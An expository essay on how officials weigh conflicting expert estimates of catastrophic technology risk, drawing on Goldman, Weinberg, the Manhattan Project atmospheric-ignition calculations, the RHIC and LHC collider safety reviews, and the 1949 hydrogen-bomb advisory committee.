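# How decision-makers settle disputes between experts about the risks of a dangerous technology

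## The problem of choosing between experts on a catastrophe

Governments, courts and research directors have sometimes had to decide whether to allow, fund, limit or stop a technology while specialists disagreed about whether it could cause a catastrophe. The disputes have concerned nuclear weapons and reactors, genetic engineering, particle colliders, laboratory work on dangerous viruses and, most recently, artificial intelligence. To settle them, these decision-makers have used private calculations, advisory committees, scientific conferences, commissioned risk studies, formal methods of pooling estimates and hearings modeled on trials. Sometimes they have overruled or removed the experts who disagreed.

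Most of these decision-makers lacked the training to check the experts' reasoning, and experts can differ enormously over how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if management's figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

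The shuttle had a record of flights, but an official deciding about a harm that has never occurred has no comparable record to use. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, describes a policymaker whose experts disagree about whether a disaster is possible, and says that a common response is to ignore the problem. In practice, this means adopting the lowest estimate without requiring anyone to defend it.

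### Four kinds of disagreement

Two experts who estimate a risk differently may disagree about the facts, about how to model the risk from those facts, about values, or about the burden of proof.

A dispute over the American supersonic airliner in the early 1970s was partly about facts. Critics feared that nitric oxide from the engines would thin the ozone layer, letting through more ultraviolet light and causing skin cancer. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg considered the link between sunlight and skin cancer beyond dispute, but saw less direct evidence that the exhaust would affect ozone. More measurement could narrow this kind of disagreement.

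Experts can also accept the same measurements but disagree about the risk because they use different models. In Weinberg's example, experiments at high doses showed that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If harm rises in proportion to dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that standard-setting bodies had accepted for the public, would raise the rate by 0.5 percent. Some indirect evidence suggested that harm at low doses rises with the square of the dose instead. A pure square law with the same doubling dose would give an increase of 0.0025 percent, which is 200 times smaller.

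Experts who agree on the harm a technology would cause may still disagree about whether to accept it, because their values differ. Two people could expect the same number of extra skin cancers from supersonic flight and disagree about whether faster travel justifies them. The advice against a crash program for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 also included moral objections of this kind.

The burden of proof is the rule, often unstated, about which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In *Policy Making in the Post-Truth World*, Rayner and Sarewitz trace disagreements about who should bear it to assumptions about nature that the ecologist C. S. Holling found among forest managers. People who think nature is robust want strong proof of damage before anyone restricts development, while people who think it is delicately balanced want proof of safety from whoever proposes to disturb it. Both groups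 may be reading the data correctly. A government can also shift the burden by decree, as the United States did when it paused funding for gain-of-function research, experiments that may make a virus more dangerous.

An official who hears only "1 in 100" and "1 in 100,000" cannot tell which of these disagreements explains the gap. The estimates may even be answers to different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die on which one face is known to carry a star and three more might. Given the same information, a person who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while a person who counts every face that might carry one would put it at 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness. Before choosing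 between two estimates, it therefore helps to look for the crux, the question whose answer would change the estimate of one side or both.

### Goldman's problem of the layperson and two experts

An official who has found the crux must still judge people who know more. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard account of this difficulty in *Experts* (2001), where he asked whether laypeople can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts while remaining laypeople. He compared a layperson to a juror who did not witness a crime but can still find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight. For similar checks on people who claim to know a subject, he listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), interests and biases, and track record. All five get weaker when the subject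 is a catastrophe without precedent.

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot assess. The outsider can still watch how the debate goes. Goldman takes it as some sign of greater expertise when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, though he warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. If the catastrophe would be unprecedented, there is also a risk that the defender of a technology correctly dismisses every accident the critic describes, but the danger lies in one that neither has thought of.

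It is also unclear how much arguments change the minds of even well-informed people on these questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which subject specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, debated threats to humanity for four months. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group materially changed the other's views.

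*Agreement from other experts* counts only so far as those experts are independent of one another. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, under which new evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis H by a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. When experts X and Y both believe H, the ratio is

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

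The first bracket is the evidence from X alone. If Y would follow X as readily when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to call a technology dangerous when it is dangerous as when it is not. Eleven experts who reached that view separately would turn even odds into 2,048 to 1, while one leader with ten followers would turn them into 2 to 1. A novel catastrophe has few specialists, and they may all rely on the same few calculations, which is also a problem for rules that average estimates. Levy adds that scientists properly depend on each other all the time, and that it takes expertise in a field to know how much dependence is too much.

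An official who relies on *appraisals by third parties* to choose between two experts must still decide who is qualified to appraise them. A credential certifies that someone has mastered a field's methods, but nobody has a credential in events that have never happened, and the experts may disagree about which field's methods apply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Levy notes, people argued over whether epidemiologists or economists should take precedence in advising on policy. He also finds that in lasting disputes, experts on both sides have excellent credentials.

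Evidence of *interests and biases* is easier to find. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But the people who understand a new technology best are often those building it, and an official who dismissed everyone with a stake might have no one left to ask. People who warn of the danger can also have a stake, in grants or prestige. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because it also undermines the agreement and appraisals that an outsider would use as a check.

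Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Laypeople in the year 2000 could not work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, laypeople can verify her expertise without sharing it. No one can have that kind of record on a catastrophe that has never happened. Rayner and Sarewitz contrast pilots and surgeons, who learn quickly whether they were right, with policy advisers, who get slow, incomplete and ambiguous feedback.

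The nearest substitute for a track record on catastrophes is accuracy on related questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk in the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, after 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The correlations were all close to zero. So far, an official who trusted the more accurate forecasters would have no clear reason to be more or less worried.

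Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Levy goes further and argues that laypeople can use the five kinds of evidence only to extend trust they already have, so the evidence doesn't help them when they have no idea whom to trust. This seems right about a private citizen following a public controversy. It applies less to an official, who, unlike Goldman's layperson, can pay for an experiment, order the two sides to answer each other in writing, and demand to know who funds them. The official's choice of procedure therefore partly determines what evidence there will be.

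### Trans-science

Some disputes would persist even if the official understood every argument. Weinberg proposed the term *trans-scientific* for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. In his best-known example, researchers would need about 8 billion mice to detect a half-percent rise in mutations directly with 95 percent confidence, and 195 million even at 60 percent confidence.

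The probability of a very rare accident is another such question. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor catastrophe by drawing a tree of possible component failures and combining the known failure rates. They might arrive at 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking that estimate by observation would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and if the estimate were right, there would be only one accident on average in that time. It is also impossible to prove that the tree includes every way the reactor might fail. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* treats this as an intrinsic limit, since the uncertainty about an event's probability grows as the event becomes rarer.

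Science can sometimes answer only part of a technical question. According to Weinberg, experts agreed that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless operators had further countermeasures, but they disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once. He wanted scientists to say openly where their science stopped, and he criticized both sides of a bitter argument over low-level radiation for refusing to admit that the question was unresolvable. He proposed leaving scientific questions to the ordinary methods of science, trans-scientific questions (those science cannot resolve) to adversarial hearings, and questions of value to politics.

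A reply in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed together questions that science can never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. The difference matters to an official considering a moratorium, a temporary halt while researchers examine the risks. A moratorium can bring an answer if science cannot answer the question yet, but it only postpones the choice if science never can.

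Engineers can sometimes make an unanswerable question matter less. By the early 1970s they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation the original rules allowed, and Weinberg reported that the standards were tightening to match. This made the argument about safe doses much less heated. Scientific experiments are harder to change in this way. *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (Johnson, 2022) points out that the whole purpose of an experiment is to go beyond existing knowledge, so its designers cannot remove the uncertainty beforehand.

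People also disagree about whether officials should ask for probabilities on such questions at all. Phillips-Robins quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who think that putting probabilities on pandemics or nuclear annihilation misleads everyone concerned. He sides with Milton Friedman, who held that people who decline to state a probability still act as if they had one. For example, an official who licenses a reactor has treated the risk as small enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a figure. Friedman's argument seems a good reply to officials who hope to avoid the question, but it gives them no reason to think that an expert's figure is well founded.

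### The hindsight trap

Years without an accident are usually weak evidence for the expert who gave the low estimate, even though they make that expert appear to have been right. Suppose an official had found Feynman's two figures equally credible and then watched 25 safe flights in a row. The official's confidence in management's figure should rise only from 50 to about 56 percent, because even if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight were correct, there would be a 78 percent chance of 25 safe flights in a row. Management's figure would become 20 times as credible as the engineers' only after about 300 safe flights.

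Many decisions about catastrophe effectively test the experts' estimates only once. Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and a decision-maker considers them equally likely to be right. If no disaster occurs, the odds shift only to about 53 to 47 in favor of the second expert. A disaster would multiply the odds in favor of the first by a thousand, but if the disaster were human extinction, no one would be left to learn from it. Every past dispute about extinction that anyone can study is therefore one in which humanity survived, whatever the odds were.

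Weinberg pointed out that no finite number of experiments can prove a thing totally harmless. For the same reason, cautious forecasters can look more skilled than they are. In the tournament results, a simple rule that always predicted "no change" did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that then did not occur. And if a dissenter (an expert whose judgment conflicts with the one officials adopt) frightens officials into adding safeguards, the warning may be part of the reason no catastrophe occurs.

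Despite the trap, the high estimate may be wrong. Years without a catastrophe are evidence for the lower one, and over many trials that evidence can be strong.

### Three tests of a procedure

Outcomes rarely show which expert was right, so it is fairer to judge a procedure by how it handled the disagreement. Three tests are useful for this.

An official can judge a procedure for settling a dispute partly by whether it produces new evidence. A laboratory test of a disputed fact does. A committee that reads the existing papers and votes may clarify the disagreement, but it gives the official another opinion to weigh and no new evidence.

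One test of how a dispute was settled is whether the dissenters' reasons reached the person deciding. A verdict or an average is not enough, since an official cannot tell from either alone whether the experts disagree about a measurement or about who should bear the burden of proof. The test applies equally to dissenters who think the danger is exaggerated.

*Could anyone check the winning estimate later?* The catastrophe itself is a poor check, for the reasons above, so the estimate has to imply something people can observe without one, such as how often a component fails or whether a weakened bacterium survives outside the laboratory. An assurance that the risk is negligible gives them nothing to observe. Where nobody can check the claims, Rayner and Sarewitz write, experts "wield their expertise with impunity." Experts who make checkable claims build the track record that Goldman hoped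 laypeople could use.

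## Internal calculations: igniting the atmosphere and particle colliders

The people building a new technology have sometimes settled fears about it themselves, by calculating whether the feared event is physically possible. They know the technology best, can work quickly, and in wartime can keep the question secret. But they rely on what they already know, and most of them want the project to go ahead. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, made such calculations in the 1940s, and physicists at particle colliders did so half a century later.

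### Teller's question about the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of about eight physicists working on bomb theory at Berkeley, asked his colleagues what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb started such reactions, and they heated the surrounding air enough to start more, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, was so alarmed that he went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

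Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski work through the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. But Bethe said that Compton never saw either set of calculations and went on worrying.

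Compton's worry became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with him in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth were more than about three in one million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

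It is unclear how much of this Compton said. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations from Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood him. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent (2003) infers that Compton probably gave the figure, because as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected it. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe called it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". If Compton did apply such a limit, he had at least decided how much risk was too much, which the later collider reviewers declined to do.

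Nobody outside the project could check the work before the first test, on July 16, 1945. Percy Bridgman, an outsider and Nobel laureate who studied high pressures, objected the following year, before an underwater test. He wrote to Bethe that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to someone outside the field.

### Energy gained against energy lost

The best-known version of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller that is usually called LA-602. It dates from August 1946, a year after the test, and Nautilus reports that it remained classified until 1973. For each temperature, the three physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose. A reaction can spread only if the air gains more energy than it loses.

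Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei react practically whenever they touch, and that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts. Hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation as they pass nuclei. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes instead of heating the air nearby.

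The report calls the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. According to the abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the safety factor falls rapidly as the starting temperature rises, to a low of about 1.6. Even at that low, under the exaggerated assumptions, the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained.

The safety factor gets that low only at temperatures around 100 billion degrees, which were far out of reach. To heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius that much, a perfectly efficient fission bomb would have to use up about 1,500 tonnes of material and put all its energy into the air. The physicists also noted that in a large enough volume of hot air, escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry off some of their energy too, which would quench the reaction before it had traveled far compared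 with the depth of the atmosphere.

The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Kent points out that the report contains nothing resembling a probability of catastrophe. The safety factor compares two amounts of energy. To turn it into a probability, a reader would need to know how likely it was that the physicists had missed something.

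Even insiders described the remaining doubt differently. In October 1945, Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk of ignition had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Bethe later wrote in a letter quoted by Inside Science that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

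Later evidence supports Bethe. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, counts more than 2,000 further detonations, the largest of about 50 megatons, and none ignited the air. Better calculations are stronger evidence because they explain why the air didn't ignite. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

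### Brookhaven and the cosmic-ray argument

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but also mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks. His comment seems to have started a second scare, according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the disaster scenarios.

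The result was *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues. They considered a black hole that swallows the Earth, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light, and a strangelet that converts ordinary matter into more strange matter. The last would require four things:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm.
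- The stable lumps carry a negative charge, so that they attract nuclei.
- A collider can make them.

The reviewers thought each of these unlikely and declared all three scenarios "firmly excluded" by well-established physics.

The cosmic-ray argument is easier for an outsider to follow. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with moons and stars for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, there should be signs of it. To estimate the risk that empty space would collapse, the reviewers compared about 10^47 natural collisions with the 200 billion planned at RHIC, and put the chance of a disaster below 2 × 10^−36.

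The argument is weaker for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates flies onward at high speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break up before it could settle and grow. But when two beams meet head-on in a collider, they can leave their products almost at rest. The limit depends on which natural collisions count as similar and how fast strangelets would emerge from them. If collisions between iron nuclei at lower energies are similar enough, the Moon's survival puts the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life below 1 in 50 billion. If the iron collisions must be at RHIC's full energy, the limit rises to 1 in 100,000. The closest match to RHIC that the reviewers considered on the Moon was gold nuclei striking iron at that energy, and for those collisions the Moon's survival sets no limit.

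Another team (Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz) looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where the products can be slow. Forming stars would sweep up any dangerous strangelets and later explode. From the observed rate of supernovas, the team put the chance of disaster at RHIC below 1 in 50 million. Jaffe and colleagues noted that this argument also had a gap, because a strangelet might decay before it reached a star and still last long enough to do harm on Earth. They admitted that observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit, and relied on theory for their conclusion.

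### Kent's objection

According to Kent, the first version of the Brookhaven reviewers' report said that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After he objected, the reviewers removed such remarks and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

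His main objection was that the reviewers had ignored how many people a disaster would kill. Multiplying the 1 in 50 million limit by a world population of 6 billion gives 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit that the revised Brookhaven report derived from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, gives 60,000. By the same arithmetic, Compton's reported threshold would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945, when the world had about 2.3 billion people.

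These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk would be zero if current theory was right. But he thought that an upper limit could reassure people by itself only if they would still run the experiment knowing that the risk was exactly that high. He argued that nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula, who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

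Kent then calculated that a policy consistent with British rules for radioactive waste would require the colliders' annual risk of global catastrophe to be far below 1 in 10^15. Counting future generations would lower that limit to 1 in 10^22. One objection he considered was that his figures ignored the benefits of research. He partly accepted this, but answered that benefits might justify a risk without making it negligible. People at both laboratories had also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid impact, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent replied that people are not normally entitled to impose an avoidable risk on others just because an unavoidable one already exists.

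His criticism seems right about the first Brookhaven report, which presented weak upper bounds on the risk as reassuring. It applies less to the revised version, which relied on theoretical arguments that he deliberately set aside. An official would still have to decide how much to trust those arguments.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for this problem. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report estimates only the probability of X given A, while the official needs the overall probability:

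P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. An official thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from argument error, the chance that the reasoning is wrong. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be 1 in a million.

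Doubt about an argument could in principle lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but when the argument puts the risk close to zero, almost any other estimate would be higher.

Ord and colleagues argue that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw, citing an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and his co-authors. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere, far larger than the risk the paper was trying to rule out.

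"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculations. Its example of a faulty model is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1, 1954. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

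The Bravo designers were therefore wrong by a factor of roughly two to four, which is more than LA-602's lowest safety factor of 1.6. The comparison is loose, because LA-602 already used exaggerated assumptions, while the Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield accurately. But their error shows that skilled physicists could miss an important reaction even when the stakes were high.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the collider safety case it relied on also had a flaw. The case did not allow for the fact that people can only observe a history in which they survived. Their corrected limit on the risk was still very low, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

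The weakest part of the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone knows what value to give it. A mistake in a safety report doesn't make the machine dangerous, and someone who puts the value at 1 in a billion rather than 1 in 1,000 would get a negligible second term. The formula mainly shows officials that a reported risk such as 1 in a billion may matter much less than the chance that the report's argument is wrong and the chance of catastrophe if it is, neither of which the report gave.

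Critics have also worried that this reasoning would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. That answer doesn't apply to colliders, because physicists have described mechanisms by which one might cause a disaster.

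### Independent arguments at CERN

A safety case can reduce argument error by using several arguments that would not all fail for the same reason. If a second, fully independent argument also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only one in a million cases. In the example above, the second term would drop from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion.

CERN's safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) took this approach to black holes. The 1999 reviewers had calculated that gravity was far too weak for RHIC to make one. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling them out at existing accelerators. Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could now produce microscopic black holes, so physicists needed reasons to think these would be harmless.

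Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, began with the cosmic-ray argument. They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs on Earth and 10^31 across the visible universe. They acknowledged that black holes from cosmic rays would move fast while those from the LHC could be slow, and gave further arguments to address this difference.

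The black holes should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nearly all physicists expected but no experiment had directly detected. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, where billions would have accumulated without any visible effect. Only stable, uncharged black holes could pass through the Earth when made by cosmic rays but remain in it when made by the LHC.

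Even those would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. If they grew quickly, they would have destroyed such stars long ago, yet astronomers observe old ones. If they grew slowly, as in theories with seven or more dimensions, the Earth would survive for billions of years.

These arguments are not fully independent, but the connection between the first two helps the case for safety. A black hole would lose its charge through a process that depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong and black holes do not evaporate, they would probably keep their charge too, and the argument from the Earth and the Sun would apply. By contrast, Kent had warned that the limits from observation at RHIC still relied on theoretical assumptions and might fail if those assumptions were wrong.

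Ord and colleagues agreed that the layers made the black-hole case much stronger, but did not think the safety report should settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They wanted specialists from outside physics to help assess such numbers. Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the CERN report, once spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If an official allows for the chance that the argument is flawed, a figure that small adds almost nothing to the total risk.

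The reviewers were also close to the project. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 report, and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help review its safety, and he wanted society to agree on acceptable limits on risk well before anyone built the machine. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also recommended that a second team try to find flaws in the case for safety, but opponents of the colliders went to court instead.

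Outsiders could at least check part of the strangelet argument against measurements. Ellis and colleagues argued that heavy-ion collisions are so hot that a strangelet forming in one would be like an ice cube forming in a furnace. By 2008, particle counts from RHIC agreed with this model, and RHIC's experiments with copper nuclei supported the 1999 reviewers' assumption that iron was a fair substitute for gold. About a thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough to start testing the model at the LHC, but physicists could do that only after switching the machine on.

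## An advisory committee overruled: the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

An official who does not want to rely on the people building a technology can ask a standing committee of experts. The members can question witnesses and one another, and few depend on the project for a living. But a committee can only advise, and an official may not be able to tell how much of the advice comes from the members' expertise. In October 1949 the committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

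The bombs of 1945 released energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, would release most of its energy by fusing deuterium nuclei, and an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) explains that deuterium cost cents per gram, while the material in a fission bomb cost hundreds of dollars per gram. Anyone who learned how to ignite deuterium could therefore make the explosion almost as large as they liked. Edward Teller had promoted the idea since 1942, but few others worked on it. Between 1947 and 1949, three senior physicists, including Teller, spent a combined total of about 11 months on it.

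### The push for the Super

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Most American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build one. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, according to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Most officials were shocked anyway, because they had forgotten the estimate or had never heard it.

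Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to his colleagues on October 5 calling for a "quantum jump" and an effort comparable to the one that produced the first atomic bomb. He made sure the memorandum also reached the White House and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, had lunch with McMahon on October 10. They told him the Soviets might already be ahead and said they feared, for the first time, that America could lose a war. Alvarez recalled that when they took their case to David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, he turned his chair around and looked out of the window.

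Teller wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless." In 1947 the Commission's advisers had worried about relying on him to judge the weapon. Enrico Fermi had told them the work needed a theorist as able as Teller but with "a high degree of pessimism" about whether it would succeed.

### What the committee wrote

The Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The nine members were scientists and engineers who had held leading positions in wartime projects. The committee's legal role was to give scientific and technical advice, but the Commission also asked it whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs.

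Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington from October 28 to 30, while the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. Earlier that month the physicist Luis Alvarez had counted Seaborg as a supporter of the bomb, so the absent member may have been the one most likely to support it. The committee heard from the diplomat George Kennan, the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber, and senior officers, including General Omar Bradley, who said the weapon's chief value would be "psychological". It did not hear from the weapon's leading advocates, including Alvarez, who was not invited and stood at the building's entrance watching people come and go.

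Lilienthal's diary shows that the members disagreed at first. On the Saturday, James Conant, the president of Harvard, flatly opposed the bomb on moral grounds. Oliver Buckley, who directed Bell Laboratories, saw no moral difference between a large explosion and a larger one. Fermi thought someone had to explore the weapon, and Lilienthal described Isidor Rabi as "completely" on the other side from Conant. By the end of Sunday, all eight opposed a crash program.

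In the first part of its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended more work on atomic weapons, including bombs for battlefield use. It also strongly favored the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. The committee therefore did not oppose nuclear weapons in general or research on fusion.

The second part dealt with the Super, and no member would endorse pursuing it with high priority. The committee explained that a fission bomb would probably have to ignite tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, which would then ignite the deuterium. Theory could not establish whether a given design would work, and experiments short of a full test would help little. Even so, the members thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

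All eight agreed that it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort then. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the bomb, and attached two statements. Six (Conant, Oppenheimer, Buckley, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith) wrote that the United States should never produce a Super, which might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build one.

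### Physics, strategy and morality in one document

The committee gave its technical estimate without any moral language, but the same technical section went on to say that using the hydrogen bomb would take the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. The majority statement combined a forecast, a political judgment and a claim about military strategy in a single paragraph. The members thought it uncertain that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, argued that building an American one would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and held that existing atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

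An official who rejected one of these claims could not easily tell whether the recommendation depended on it. The majority's recommendation does not seem to have depended on the Soviet timetable. If atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, the United States could do without the Super even if the Soviets got one early. Fermi and Rabi's position was less clear. They called the program wrong on ethical principle, but they also proposed a joint pledge and did not say what should happen if the Soviets refused it. The Commission told Truman that the two men would give up the bomb only if the Soviets promised to do the same.

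Critics later accused Oppenheimer and his colleagues of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support a moral objection. York thinks the text refutes this, since in 1949 they could hardly have given the program better odds. That seems right about the main estimate, which put the odds slightly better than even. But the majority also wrote that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon at all, which was consistent with the estimate but would leave a reader more pessimistic.

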